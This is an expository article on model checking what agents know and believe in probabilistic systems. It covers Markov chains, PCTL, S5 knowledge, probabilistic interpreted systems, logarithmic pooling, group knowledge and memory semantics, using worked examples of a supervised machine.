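# Model checking what autonomous agents know and believe in probabilistic systems

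## Agents, Markov chains and the logic of knowledge

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Engineers use it mostly on hardware designs and communication protocols. Since the end of the 1990s, researchers have also applied it to groups of *agents*, which are robots, programs or people that act on their own and see only part of their surroundings. The properties of interest then include what an agent knows. For example, a program that supervises a machine may see only its indicator panel, and we may want to determine whether the program knows, when the panel is green, that the machine is likely to finish its task. This requires a model of how the machine moves at random and a definition of knowing that a computer can evaluate on that model.

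### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A model checker takes a model of a system and a formula that expresses a property in a formal logic, and determines whether the model satisfies the formula (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007, *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*). The model is a finite set of states with the possible moves between them. For a given starting state the answer is yes or no, and most algorithms find it by computing the set of all states where the formula holds. They begin with the smallest parts of the formula and work outwards, marking each state with every part that is true there. Konur, Fisher and Schewe, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems via Combined Model Checking*, likewise define a checker as a procedure that adds the true subformulas to each state's list of facts.

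Testing runs the system itself a limited number of times, so even a thousand good runs don't guarantee that the next will be good. A model checker instead covers every path through a model of the system, including infinite paths, which is possible because the model has finitely many states. A positive result holds for the real system only as far as the model is faithful to it. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description, so thirty yes-or-no variables can give more than a billion states. Ramesh and Rao's *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics* acknowledges that exhaustive exploration gives accurate results but notes that it often takes a lot of computation. It proposes statistical model checking, which samples runs of the model and is faster but gives up certainty.

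### States, chance and time

Suppose the supervised machine is always in one of four states: *sound* and running, *worn* and running, *done*, or *failed*. Each state carries *labels*, which are the basic facts true in it. Here the panel is green in both running states, blue in *done* and red in *failed*. At every tick of a clock the machine moves with these probabilities:

| From | to sound | to worn | to done | to failed |
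|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| worn | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the *transition matrix*, and each of its rows adds up to one. The states and the matrix together make a *Markov chain*, a system that moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Delgado (2007), in the Rio de Janeiro doctoral thesis *Modelagem e Verificação de Propriedades Epistêmicas em Sistemas Multi-Agentes*, attributes the wide use of Markov chains mainly to this lack of memory, which makes models simpler to build and analyse.

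A *path* is an infinite sequence of states that the chain can follow. The probability that a path begins with a given sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. If the chain starts in *sound*, the probability that its path begins "sound, sound, done" is 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225.

Temporal operators make statements about paths:

- "Next φ" is true of a path if φ holds at the state after the first.
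- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every state before that point.
- "Eventually φ" is true if φ holds anywhere on the path. It is the special case of "until" in which nothing is required of the earlier states.

From *sound*, "next done" has probability 0.45. "Eventually done" includes the paths that finish at the first step, the second, the third and so on, so its probability is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.1125 + … = 0.9. From *worn*, the same calculation gives 0.4. The probability that a sound machine finishes within three steps is 0.7875, just below 0.8.

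Older temporal logics contain no numbers. In CTL (computation tree logic), the best-known branching-time logic, every temporal operator is paired with "on all paths" or "on some path". "On all paths, eventually done" is false at *sound* because the machine might fail, and would still be false if the chance of failure were one in a billion. PCTL, the probabilistic version of CTL, replaces "all paths" with a probability bound. The formula P≥0.8(eventually done) holds at a state if the paths from there that reach *done* have a total probability of at least 0.8. A checker given this formula and the machine above returns the states *sound* and *done*.

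### Knowledge as truth in every state left open

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, defines what an agent knows in terms of possible worlds. These are the actual world and any others that the agent's information does not rule out. The agent knows a fact if it is true in all of them. Someone walking through San Francisco in sunshine, with no news from London, knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is sunny in London.

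The possible worlds of a computer system are easy to identify. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, start from the *global state*, which consists of the state of the environment and the *local state* of every component. A component's local state is the information it has at that moment. Two global states are *indistinguishable* to a component if its local state is the same in both. The component knows φ in a global state if φ is true in every global state it cannot distinguish from that one. Logicians write this as Kφ, with a subscript for the agent if there are several.

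The supervisor's local state is the colour of the panel. While the panel is green, the supervisor cannot tell *sound* from *worn*. It knows that the machine is running, since this is true in both states, but not whether the machine is worn.

When there is more than one agent, an agent can know things about what the others know. Fagin and Halpern's textbook gives an example with three cards, A, B and C. Two players get one card each and the third lies face down, so there are six possible deals. If player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, then player 1 considers two deals possible, the actual one and the one in which player 2 holds C, and so knows that player 2 has B or C. Player 1 also knows that player 2 does not know who has A, because in both deals player 2 cannot tell whether A is in player 1's hand or on the table. To evaluate such nested claims, the model must include deals that player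 1 can rule out. For example, player 1 knows that the deal is not B to player 1 and C to player 2, but considers it possible that player 2 considers that deal possible.

Several laws follow from the definition. Whatever an agent knows is true, because it holds in every state the agent cannot exclude, and the actual state is always one of them. Philosophers have taken this law to be the main difference between knowledge and belief, which can be false. An agent also knows what it knows, and knows what it does not know. Both of these laws hold because states that share a local state also share a list of alternatives, so a claim about that list is either true in all those states or false in all of them. For example, the supervisor does not know whether the machine is worn, and it knows that it does not know. Logicians call this set of laws S5.

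In S5, agents also know every formula that is true throughout the model and every logical consequence of what they know. These two principles, together called *logical omniscience*, are harder to accept as a description of any real reasoner, because a person who knows the rules of arithmetic would then know the answer to every sum.

The difficulty eases if knowledge is understood as what Fagin and colleagues called an "external" notion in 1986. The designer uses it to reason about the system, but a process cannot use it to answer questions. They contrasted it with the classical approach in artificial intelligence, in which knowledge consists of stored data structures such as sentences in a database. In the external approach, what a component knows depends only on what information its state carries. If a wire's voltage is high only when a valve is open, then a wire with high voltage "knows"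 that the valve is open, although it does no reasoning. Likewise, the supervisor knows that the machine is running whenever the panel is green, even if its code never draws that conclusion. A positive result therefore shows that the agent's state carries the information, but not that the agent will compute anything from it or act on it, which is a serious gap for a designer who wants to rely on the agent's behaviour.

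### Likely, known to be likely, and thought likely

Three claims about the green panel sound similar in English. The first is that the machine is likely to finish. Whether this is true depends only on the machine's state, whatever anyone has observed. At a threshold of 0.8, it is true of a sound machine, which finishes with probability 0.9, and false of a worn one, which finishes with probability 0.4.

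The second claim, written K(P≥0.8(eventually done)), is that the supervisor knows the machine is likely to finish. It requires the first claim to be true in every state with a green panel. It is false here, even when the machine is sound, because the supervisor cannot rule out the worn state, where the first claim is false.

The third claim is that the supervisor thinks the machine is likely to finish. Evaluating it requires weights for the open alternatives, which the definition of K does not include. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic (Extended Abstract)* (2016) takes them from a *common prior*, a single probability distribution over the possible histories of the system that all the agents share. Suppose that 95% of machines start out sound. Both kinds leave the running states at the same rate, so whenever the panel is green later, the probability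 that the machine is sound is still 0.95. The supervisor's probability that the machine will finish is therefore 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875.

| Actual state | Likely to finish? | Known to be likely? | Thought likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | yes (0.9) | no | yes (0.875) |
| worn | no (0.4) | no | yes (0.875) |

In the second row, the supervisor is confident and wrong about this particular machine, although its reasoning is correct. Conversely, if half of all machines started out worn, the supervisor's estimate would drop to 0.65, and it would not think success likely even when the machine was sound.

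Knowledge is the most demanding of the three. If the supervisor knows that finishing is likely, then it is likely, because whatever is known is true. The supervisor must also think it likely, since an average of numbers that are all at least 0.8 is at least 0.8. But the supervisor need not know which state the machine is in. Suppose a better part raised a worn machine's chance of finishing from 0.4 to 0.84. The supervisor would then know from the green panel that finishing was likely, while still being unable to tell *sound* from *worn*. The machine could still fail, because the supervisor would know only that finishing was likely.

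A designer should choose between the two claims about the supervisor according to what is at stake. Knowledge gives a guarantee for each state separately, so a single bad state, however rare, invalidates it. The weighted version tolerates rare bad states, but its correctness depends on the prior. "Believes" is vaguer than either and has several competing definitions in the literature.

### How the two kinds of checker came together

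The logic of knowledge is older than model checking. Georg Henrik von Wright worked on it in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on the subject. Their models consisted of abstract worlds with relations between them. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, reports the usual complaint that such models don't clearly correspond to the states a computer can be in. *Interpreted systems* addressed this complaint by using global states as worlds and defining knowledge in terms of local states. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, three groups arrived at the idea independently in the 1980s: Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein. A book by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi then made it popular. An early use was in distributed computing, where Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed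 Environment* treated communication as a change in a system's state of knowledge and argued that protocol designers already reason this way informally.

Verification at first meant proving theorems, and it attracted little attention because of the complexity of some of these logics. Clarke and Emerson, and separately Queille and Sifakis, had introduced an alternative, model checking, for temporal logic in the early 1980s. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, van der Meyden and Shilov were the first to apply it to knowledge, in a paper from the end of the 1990s. MCK was the first available checker for formulas that combine time and knowledge, and MCMAS came after it. More recently, *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a new modelling language and a checking algorithm for a logic of strategy and knowledge.

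The dining cryptographers protocol, a favourite test case, shows both what these tools can do and what they lack. Three cryptographers have dined together, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. Each neighbouring pair secretly flips a coin. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see match, except that a payer announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid, and the two who did not pay should be unable to tell which of the others did. This requirement is about knowledge, and Lomuscio and Penczek report that checkers can verify the protocol for eight cryptographers and more, with about 10³⁶ states. But the check ignores how likely a coin is to land on each side. The protocol would still pass if the coins came up heads nine times in ten, although a diner who knew about the bias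 and had no prior suspicion could then be 90 per cent sure which of the others had paid.

Probabilistic model checkers, by contrast, did not handle knowledge. PRISM, the best known, evaluates PCTL formulas on Markov chains and related models but has no operator for what an agent knows. In 2007 Delgado wrote that she knew of no earlier work on checking time and knowledge together in probabilistic models. Her thesis added the operator K to PCTL, and in 2009 she and her supervisor, Mario Benevides, published the approach. She called the logic K-PCTL, but PCTL with a knowledge operator is more often called PCTLK. *Model Checking Epistemic and Probabilistic Properties of Multi-Agent Systems* (Wan, Bentahar and Ben Hamza, 2011) also addresses the combination of PCTL and knowledge.

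Delgado and Benevides described how to build such a checker by extending PRISM. Konur and colleagues preferred to leave existing checkers unchanged and pass results between them, since otherwise every new mixture of logics would need a new tool. Their procedure gives each part of a formula to the checker that handles its outermost operator, and stores the result as a new label for the other checker to use. For the supervisor's formula, the probability checker would label *sound* and *done* as states where finishing is likely. The knowledge checker would then treat "likely" as a basic fact and find that the supervisor knows it only in *done*, where the panel is blue and the task is already complete.

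Later work expanded what the agents can do. In *Modeling and verifying probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems using knowledge and social commitments*, Sultan, Bentahar and colleagues (2014) added the commitments agents make to one another and implemented their techniques with PRISM. Fu, Turrini and colleagues studied agents that choose their actions based on what they have observed, so the probabilities depend on the agents' choices as well as on the machine.

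## How a probabilistic interpreted system is built

A *probabilistic interpreted system* combines the local and global states of an interpreted system with a Markov chain, so one model describes both what each agent observes and how the system changes state at random. In *Logic and Model Checking by Imprecise Probabilistic Interpreted Systems*, Termine, Antonucci and colleagues call it the usual reference model for knowledge and belief in random multi-agent systems. They take it from Wan and colleagues, who published a conference paper in 2011 and a fuller journal version in 2013.

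### Local states, actions and global states

Suppose the supervised machine starts out healthy but can develop a fault while running. The panel stays green when a fault appears, turns red only if the machine breaks down, and turns blue if the machine finishes its task. A technician also watches the machine, through a sensor that shows only whether there is a fault.

The model starts from a set of local states for each agent. The supervisor's local states are the three colours of the panel, and the technician's are "fault" and "no fault". Everything else relevant belongs to the *environment*, which has its own states. Here the environment is the machine, which can be healthy, running with a hidden fault, broken down, or finished.

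Each agent also has a set of *actions* and a *protocol*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each of the agent's local states. Since the rule depends only on the local state, an agent must give each action the same probability in situations it cannot tell apart. If the supervisor had a stop button, it would be equally likely to press it whether or not the machine had a hidden fault, because the panel is green either way. In this example the supervisor and the technician only watch, so each has a single action.

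The environment also has actions and a protocol. While the machine is healthy, it carries on with probability 0.4, develops a fault with probability 0.1 and finishes with probability 0.5. While it has a hidden fault, it carries on with probability 0.2, breaks down with probability 0.6 and finishes with probability 0.2. Once it has broken down or finished, it stays in that state.

A *joint action* consists of one action from every agent and one from the environment, all taken at the same time step. An *evolution function* determines the next global state from the current one and the joint action. If the machine is healthy and the joint action is "watch, watch, finish", in the next global state the machine has finished, the panel is blue and the sensor shows no fault.

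A global state lists the machine's condition, the colour of the panel and the reading of the sensor, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible combinations. But the machine's condition determines the other two values, so only four combinations are *reachable*, meaning the system can get to them from its starting state by moves of positive probability. A *labelling function* assigns labels to each reachable state.

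| State | Machine | Panel | Sensor | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | healthy | green | no fault | running |
| s2 | hidden fault | green | fault | running, faulty |
| s3 | broken down | red | fault | faulty |
| s4 | finished | blue | no fault | finished |

The choice of states limits what a formula can express. A machine that finishes despite a hidden fault enters s4, where "faulty" is false, so the model keeps no record of the fault. To find out whether a finished machine needs repair, an engineer would have to split s4 in two.

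The machine's probabilities give the transition matrix:

| From | to s1 | to s2 | to s3 | to s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The global states that an agent cannot tell apart form an *equivalence class*. The supervisor's classes are {s1, s2}, {s3} and {s4}, and the technician's are {s1, s4} and {s2, s3}. Unlike the supervisor, the technician can detect a hidden fault but cannot tell a healthy running machine from one that has finished.

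Formally, a probabilistic interpreted system for agents 1 to n consists of:

- a finite set S of global states;
- an initial distribution ι, which gives the probability of starting in each state (here 1 for s1 and 0 for the others);
- a transition matrix T, where T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step;
- for each agent i, an equivalence relation ~ᵢ, where s ~ᵢ s′ means that i's local state is the same in s and s′;
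- a labelling function l, which gives the set of basic facts true in each state.

This list omits actions and protocols because they matter only for working out T. Presentations also differ over the relation ~ᵢ. Termine's *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics* derives it from the agents' local states. Termine and colleagues instead list it as a separate ingredient, which lets a modeller write down a partition that does not match what the agent observes. Deriving ~ᵢ is safer, since every knowledge claim depends on it.

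### From joint actions to one matrix

In the machine example, the matrix was easy to find because only the environment acted. With several active agents, T has to combine all their protocols. Suppose that the agents choose independently given their local states, and that the evolution function is deterministic. The probability of a joint action is then the product of the probabilities that the protocols assign to its component actions, and T(s, s′) is the sum of these products over all joint actions that lead from s to s′.

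For example, two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for one. At each tick each robot either moves or holds, with probability 0.5. A robot that moves alone gets through, but if both move they block each other and both are still waiting at the next tick. The four joint actions have probability 0.25 each:

| Joint action | Next state |
|---|---|
| A moves, B holds | A through, B waiting |
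| A holds, B moves | A waiting, B through |
| both hold | both waiting |
| both move | both waiting |

The last two lead to the same state, so the robots are still waiting with probability 0.5. They never get through together.

Joint actions are necessary here because the result of one robot's move depends on what the other does. Each robot gets through with probability 0.25, so treating the moves as independent would give a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 that both get through at once.

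If the agents don't affect each other, the probability of a global move is the product of the probabilities of each agent's own move from its old local state to its new one. For example, suppose two machines are in separate buildings, and at each tick machine A keeps running with probability 0.9 and machine B with probability 0.8. The probability that both keep running is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying local probabilities in this way is a special case of the joint-action method. It also fits the definition of an ordinary interpreted system in Termine's thesis, where a global transition occurs exactly when every agent passes from its local state in the old global state to its local state in the new one.

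Both methods assume that every protocol assigns probabilities to an agent's actions. If a protocol only lists the actions an agent may take, the system has no single transition matrix until a scheduler fixes the choices.

### Pooling the agents' matrices

For probabilistic systems, however, both Termine and Termine and colleagues obtain the global matrix in another way, by *logarithmic pooling*. Each agent i has a matrix Tⁱ of its own over the whole set of global states. To find the global probability of moving from s to s′, one multiplies the agents' entries for that move and rescales:

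T(s, s′) = η × T¹(s, s′) × … × Tⁿ(s, s′)

The factor η makes each row add up to one. The joint paper's formula for η appears to contain a misprint. Its denominator adds up a single agent's probabilities and omits s′, so the rescaled row might not add up to one. The thesis gives only the condition that η must meet. Dividing by the sum of the products over all possible next states, including s′, meets this condition. The thesis combines the agents' initial distributions in the same way.

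Pooling resembles the product over local components, but its purpose is to merge several opinions about one process. Suppose two engineers estimate the chance that a single machine will still be running at the next tick, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.8. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for running and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for stopping. After rescaling so that the two values sum to 1, the chance of running is 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97.

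This is higher than either estimate, which is reasonable if the engineers began with no leaning either way and drew on separate evidence. Each then has an independent reason to expect the machine to keep running, and Bayes' rule also gives 0.97. If both had read the same logbook, pooling would count the same evidence twice. The usual form of logarithmic pooling guards against this by raising each opinion to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Powers of one half give about 0.86, which lies between the two estimates. The version in Termine's work has no such powers.

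Pooling also gives every agent a veto, because a zero for a move in one agent's matrix makes the pooled entry zero too, however likely the other agents think the move is. If every possible move has a zero from at least one agent, all the products are zero and the pooled row does not exist.

For the two machines in separate buildings, pooling may or may not give the right answer. The true probabilities are the products of the local ones. To apply pooling, each machine needs a matrix over the global states, and so its matrix must contain some assumption about the other machine. There are at least three natural choices:

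| Next state (both now running) | True value | Pooled: other machine's states equally likely | Pooled: other machine never changes | Pooled: both matrices already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both running | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.930 |
| only A running | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.058 |
| only B running | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.011 |
| both stopped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 |

If each matrix treats all the other machine's next states as equally likely, these assumptions cancel out during rescaling, so pooling gives the true values. This works for any number of independent agents.

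The other two choices would make a safety check far too optimistic. Someone who reads "the behaviour of machine A" as "A moves while B stays put" will write a matrix for A in which B never stops, and a matrix for B in which A never stops. The only outcome both matrices allow is that both machines keep running, so neither ever stops in the pooled model. If instead both matrices already describe the whole system correctly, pooling squares every probability before rescaling, which lowers the chance that at least one machine stops from 0.28 to 0.07.

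Termine and colleagues describe the agents' matrices in ways that leave room for these mistakes. With precise probabilities, each matrix describes "the stochastic behaviour of the single agent", which suggests a product over components or joint actions. With interval-valued matrices, the entries are those compatible with an agent's beliefs, which suits pooling better. A modeller should therefore use joint actions when agents act on one another, the product over local components when they act independently, and pooling when several sources estimate the same transitions. In the example of the supervisor and the technician, there is nothing to combine because neither influences the machine.

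### States or whole histories

The finite definition treats an agent's alternatives as states, regardless of when or how the system reached them. In the example, the machine is certain to begin in s1, but the supervisor, which sees a green panel, does not know at the start that there is no fault, because s2 is in the same class as s1. The supervisor in this model has no clock, so it cannot use the fact that no time has passed.

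Joseph Halpern's 2003 book gives a more general definition that includes time and memory. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) uses a version whose basic object is a *run*, a complete history that specifies the global state at every tick from zero onwards. A *point* is a run together with a time. Indistinguishability holds between points instead of states. Each agent has a probability distribution at each point, and in the most general form these distributions can be unrelated to one another.

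Van der Meyden and Patra add two restrictions. The first is that the system is *synchronous*, which means that agents always know the time. Without this it is harder to say what an agent's probabilities should be, since one run could pass through several of the points that the agent considers possible. The second is the common prior, here a distribution over runs. An agent's probability for a statement φ at a given point is then a conditional probability:

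(prior probability of the runs that fit the agent's local state at that time and on which φ is true then) / (prior probability of all the runs that fit the agent's local state at that time)

The denominator must not be zero. It is always positive in systems that come from a finite Markov chain, because at least one path of positive probability leads to whatever the agent has observed.

A program cannot take a set of infinite runs as input, so van der Meyden and Patra generate the set from a finite *partially observed Markov chain*. The chain consists of states, initial probabilities, a transition matrix, labels, and a function for each agent that gives its observation in each state. The four-state example has this form, with the panel's colour as the supervisor's observation and the sensor's reading as the technician's. The same chain produces different systems depending on what the agents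 remember. An agent's local state is the current time and its current observation under the *clock semantics*, and the whole sequence of its observations so far under *synchronous perfect recall*.

For the supervisor both versions give the same result, because a panel that is green now has been green all along. The probabilities at the first few ticks are:

| Tick | Healthy (s1) | Hidden fault (s2) | Chance of a fault, given green |
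|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.30 |

At tick 0 the supervisor now knows that there is no fault. As the panel stays green, the supervisor's probability of a hidden fault rises towards one third. An agent with perfect recall can compute each probability from the one before, without going back to the prior. At tick 1 the supervisor gives s1 probability 0.8 and s2 probability 0.2. One step of the matrix turns these into 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for s1 and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 for s2. If the panel is still green, the probability of a fault is 0.12 / 0.44, or 0.27, as in the table. The finite definition has a single class {s1, s2} for all times and does not provide this probability.

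Memory affects what the technician knows. Suppose the sensor shows no fault at tick 0, a fault at tick 1 and no fault at tick 2. In this model a fault can disappear only if the machine finishes, so a technician with perfect recall knows at tick 2 that the machine has finished. A technician with only a clock and the current reading must also allow for a machine that has been healthy throughout and is still running. The runs with no fault showing at tick 2 have a total probability of 0.88, of which 0.16 comes from runs where the machine is still running. This technician therefore assigns a probability of about 0.18 (0.16/0.88) to the machine not having finished.

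The right definition depends on the agent. The state-based model suits a program that reads its inputs afresh at each tick and stores nothing, and perfect recall suits one that keeps a complete log. Many real programs store only part of their history, and the state-based model can represent them if the modeller puts that memory into the local state. The technician needs only one extra bit, which records whether the sensor has ever shown a fault. This bit splits s4 into "finished without a fault" and "finished after a fault", so the model grows from four states to five. In the "finished after a fault" state, the technician knows that the machine has finished. A longer memory needs more states, because every distinction that an agent can remember may split each global state again. A complete log over unlimited time would require infinitely many states.

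## Checking knowledge by partitioning the states

If a probabilistic interpreted system has finitely many states, a program can work out what an agent knows by grouping the states in which the agent's local state is the same, then checking whether the statement in question is true throughout each group. Choosing the right groups is the hard part, especially when the question concerns several agents at once or an agent that remembers.

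### The algorithm

The checker finds Sat(φ), the set of states where φ holds, for each subformula φ, starting with the smallest. For a basic fact, this is the set of states labelled with that fact. For "not φ" it is every state outside Sat(φ), and for "φ and ψ" it is the intersection of Sat(φ) and Sat(ψ). If φ is a claim about the probability of future events, the checker calculates that probability from every state and keeps the states where the claim is true.

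To find Sat(Kφ) for an agent, the checker then does the following:

1. It sorts the reachable states into equivalence classes according to the agent's local state.
2. It compares each class with Sat(φ).
3. If the whole class lies inside Sat(φ), it adds the whole class to Sat(Kφ). If even one state of the class lies outside, it adds none of them.

A class always goes in or stays out as a whole because all its states have the same list of alternatives.

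In the four-state example, the machine is healthy in s1, has a hidden fault in s2, has broken down in s3 and has finished in s4. "Not faulty" is true in s1 and s4. The supervisor sees the panel, so its classes are {s1, s2}, {s3} and {s4}, and only {s4} lies inside {s1, s4}. In s1 the supervisor does not know that there is no fault, because s2 is in the same class. The technician sees the fault sensor, so its classes are {s1, s4} and {s2, s3}. "Not faulty" is true in every state of {s1, s4}, so the technician knows in s1 that there is no fault.

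Checking one class at a time tests φ at most once per state, since each state belongs to only one class, and the checker can leave a class as soon as it finds a state where φ is false. Checking each state separately, by testing φ in every state that the agent cannot tell from it, repeats the same tests for every member of a class. With a million states in a thousand classes of a thousand, this could take a billion tests, compared with at most a million when going class by class.

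Lomuscio and Penczek give an equivalent procedure that collects the states where φ is false, adds every state the agent cannot distinguish from one of these, and returns all the other states. For the supervisor, "not faulty" is false in s2 and s3, and s1 cannot be distinguished from s2, so only s4 is left. This form suits the checker MCMAS, which stores sets of states as *ordered binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs of yes-or-no functions, instead of listing states individually. MCMAS treats two global states as indistinguishable to an agent when the agent's part of both is equal.

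Both procedures must leave out unreachable states. If the checker kept all 24 combinations in the example instead of the four that can occur, the technician's "no fault" class would include combinations in which the machine has a hidden fault that the sensor misses. The technician would then never know that the machine was free of faults, although the sensor in this model is never wrong.

A checker can refute a knowledge claim without computing the whole partition, by finding one reachable state where the agent's local state is the same and φ is false. The *bounded model checking* that Lomuscio and Penczek describe looks for such a state on short paths from the initial state, and lengthens the paths until it finds one or reaches the maximum depth of the model. For the supervisor in s1, the one-step path from s1 to s2 is enough to refute the claim. *Model Checking TEL* (2015), a handbook chapter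 on these methods, also presents partial-order reduction, which shrinks the model by removing redundant states. This reduction needs more care with knowledge than with time alone, because a state that adds nothing to the possible futures may still be the only counterexample in some agent's class.

### Knowledge about knowledge

The checker handles nested claims with the same method. It evaluates the innermost K, treats the result as a new label and moves outwards. Suppose we ask whether the technician knows that the supervisor does not know "not faulty". The supervisor knows "not faulty" only in s4, so "the supervisor does not know it" is true in s1, s2 and s3. The technician's class {s2, s3} lies inside this set, but {s1, s4} does not. The technician therefore does not know this in s1, because the technician cannot rule out s4, where the machine has finished and the supervisor sees a blue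 panel and knows that there was no fault.

However, the supervisor knows in all four states that the technician knows whether there is a fault, because this is true in every state. In s1 and s4 the technician knows that there is no fault, and in s2 and s3 the technician knows that there is one. A designer could use this result to justify a rule that the supervisor asks the technician before relying on a green panel.

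Each K requires one more pass through the states, so a formula with three nested K's needs three passes. The order of nesting matters because each pass uses a different agent's partition.

### What a group knows

Three notions of group knowledge are standard. *Everybody knows* φ if each member of the group knows it. φ is *distributed knowledge* if the members could work it out by pooling their information. It is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

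"Everybody knows", distributed knowledge and common knowledge all use relations built from the members' individual ones. For "everybody knows", two states are related if at least one member cannot tell them apart, so the relation is the union of the members' relations. For distributed knowledge, two states are related only if no member can tell them apart, which gives the intersection. For common knowledge, two states are related if they are connected by a chain of states in which some member cannot tell each state from the next. This relation is the *transitive closure* of the union.

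For the supervisor and the technician, the intersection leaves every state in a class by itself, because the panel separates s1 from s4 and s2 from s3, and the sensor separates s1 from s2. Together, the two agents can always identify the state. The chains, by contrast, put all four states in a single class, because the supervisor links s1 to s2 and the technician links s1 to s4 and s2 to s3.

| Claim about "not faulty" | States where it is true |
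|---|---|
| it is true | s1, s4 |
| the supervisor knows it | s4 |
| the technician knows it | s1, s4 |
| everybody knows it | s4 |
| it is distributed knowledge | s1, s4 |
| it is common knowledge | none |

In s1, "not faulty" is distributed knowledge because the technician knows it. "Running and not faulty" is also distributed knowledge in s1, although neither agent knows it alone. The supervisor knows that the machine is running, the technician knows that it is not faulty, and they would learn the combined statement if they compared readings.

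Even in s4, where both agents know that there is no fault, this is not common knowledge. The technician cannot rule out s1, where the supervisor would be unsure. In this model, only statements that are true in all four states are common knowledge. Common knowledge matters when agents must act together and each will act only if sure that the other will too.

"Everybody knows" needs separate treatment because its relation does not divide the states into classes. The supervisor cannot tell s2 from s1, and the technician cannot tell s1 from s4, so the union of their relations relates s2 to s1 and s1 to s4. But it does not relate s2 to s4, since the supervisor sees green in one and blue in the other, and the technician sees a fault in one and none in the other. The union is therefore not transitive, so it is not an equivalence relation. Termine and colleagues nevertheless write as if it had equivalence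 classes like the other two.

A programmer who took this literally could leave out a state that belongs in the answer or include one that doesn't. Merging all linked states into one class would compute common knowledge instead, and the checker would leave out s4, where everybody does know "not faulty". Treating the states related to s4, which are s1 and s4, as a class would add both to the answer because both satisfy "not faulty", although the supervisor does not know "not faulty" in s1.

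The remedy is to compute Sat(Kφ) for each member and keep the states that appear in all of these sets. This follows Lomuscio and Penczek's definition, which treats "everybody knows" as a conjunction of individual claims. Their procedure, which works from counterexamples, also gives the right answer with the union of the members' relations, because it never uses classes. Their printed definition of distributed knowledge mistakenly requires φ to be true in every state that at least one member considers possible, which is the condition for "everybody knows". Their algorithm, though, correctly uses the intersection of the relations.

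For common knowledge, Lomuscio and Penczek repeat the "everybody knows" step until the result stops changing. In the example, everybody knows "not faulty" only in s4. But in s4 the technician cannot exclude s1, where not everybody knows this, so the next round leaves no states. Alternatively, a program can find the linked classes once and then run the ordinary partition algorithm on them.

### How memory changes the partition

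All these results assume the *observational* semantics, in which an agent sees only the present, so states that look alike to it are in the same class whatever the time. UNSW, the Australian university that offers the MCK checker, lists this semantics as an option alongside the clock and perfect recall semantics that van der Meyden and Patra use. The rule for K is the same in all three, but the checker sorts different things into classes: states in the observational case, states paired with times if the agent has a clock, and whole histories if it has perfect recall.

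Suppose the supervisor sees a blue panel at tick 2, and we want to check whether it knows that the machine has never had a fault. Three histories lead to a finished machine at that time: s1–s1–s4, s1–s2–s4 and s1–s4–s4. A supervisor with only a clock has all three in one class, and it does not know because the machine had a fault in s1–s2–s4. A supervisor with perfect recall also remembers the colour at tick 1. If the panel was already blue then, only s1–s4–s4 remains, and the supervisor knows that there was never a fault. If it was green, the other two histories remain, and the supervisor does not know.

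A clock can also create common knowledge. At tick 0 the machine is certainly in s1 and both agents know the time, so "not faulty" is common knowledge. At tick 1 it no longer is, because the machine may be in s1, s2 or s4, and the agents' uncertainties link these states in a chain. From tick 2 onwards, all four states are possible at every tick, and each agent's classes are the same as in the observational case. For questions about the machine's present state, a checker for agents with clocks therefore needs only three partitions here, one each for ticks 0 and 1 and one for all later ticks.

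With perfect recall, the checker doesn't have to store every history to find out what an agent knows about the present state. It can keep a set of candidate states instead. At each tick it replaces the candidates by all the states that they can move to, and then removes those that conflict with the new observation. The technician's set develops as follows if the sensor shows no fault at the start, a fault at the next two ticks, and then no fault again:

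| Tick | Sensor | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fault | s1 |
| 1 | fault | s2 |
| 2 | fault | s2, s3 |
| 3 | no fault | s4 |

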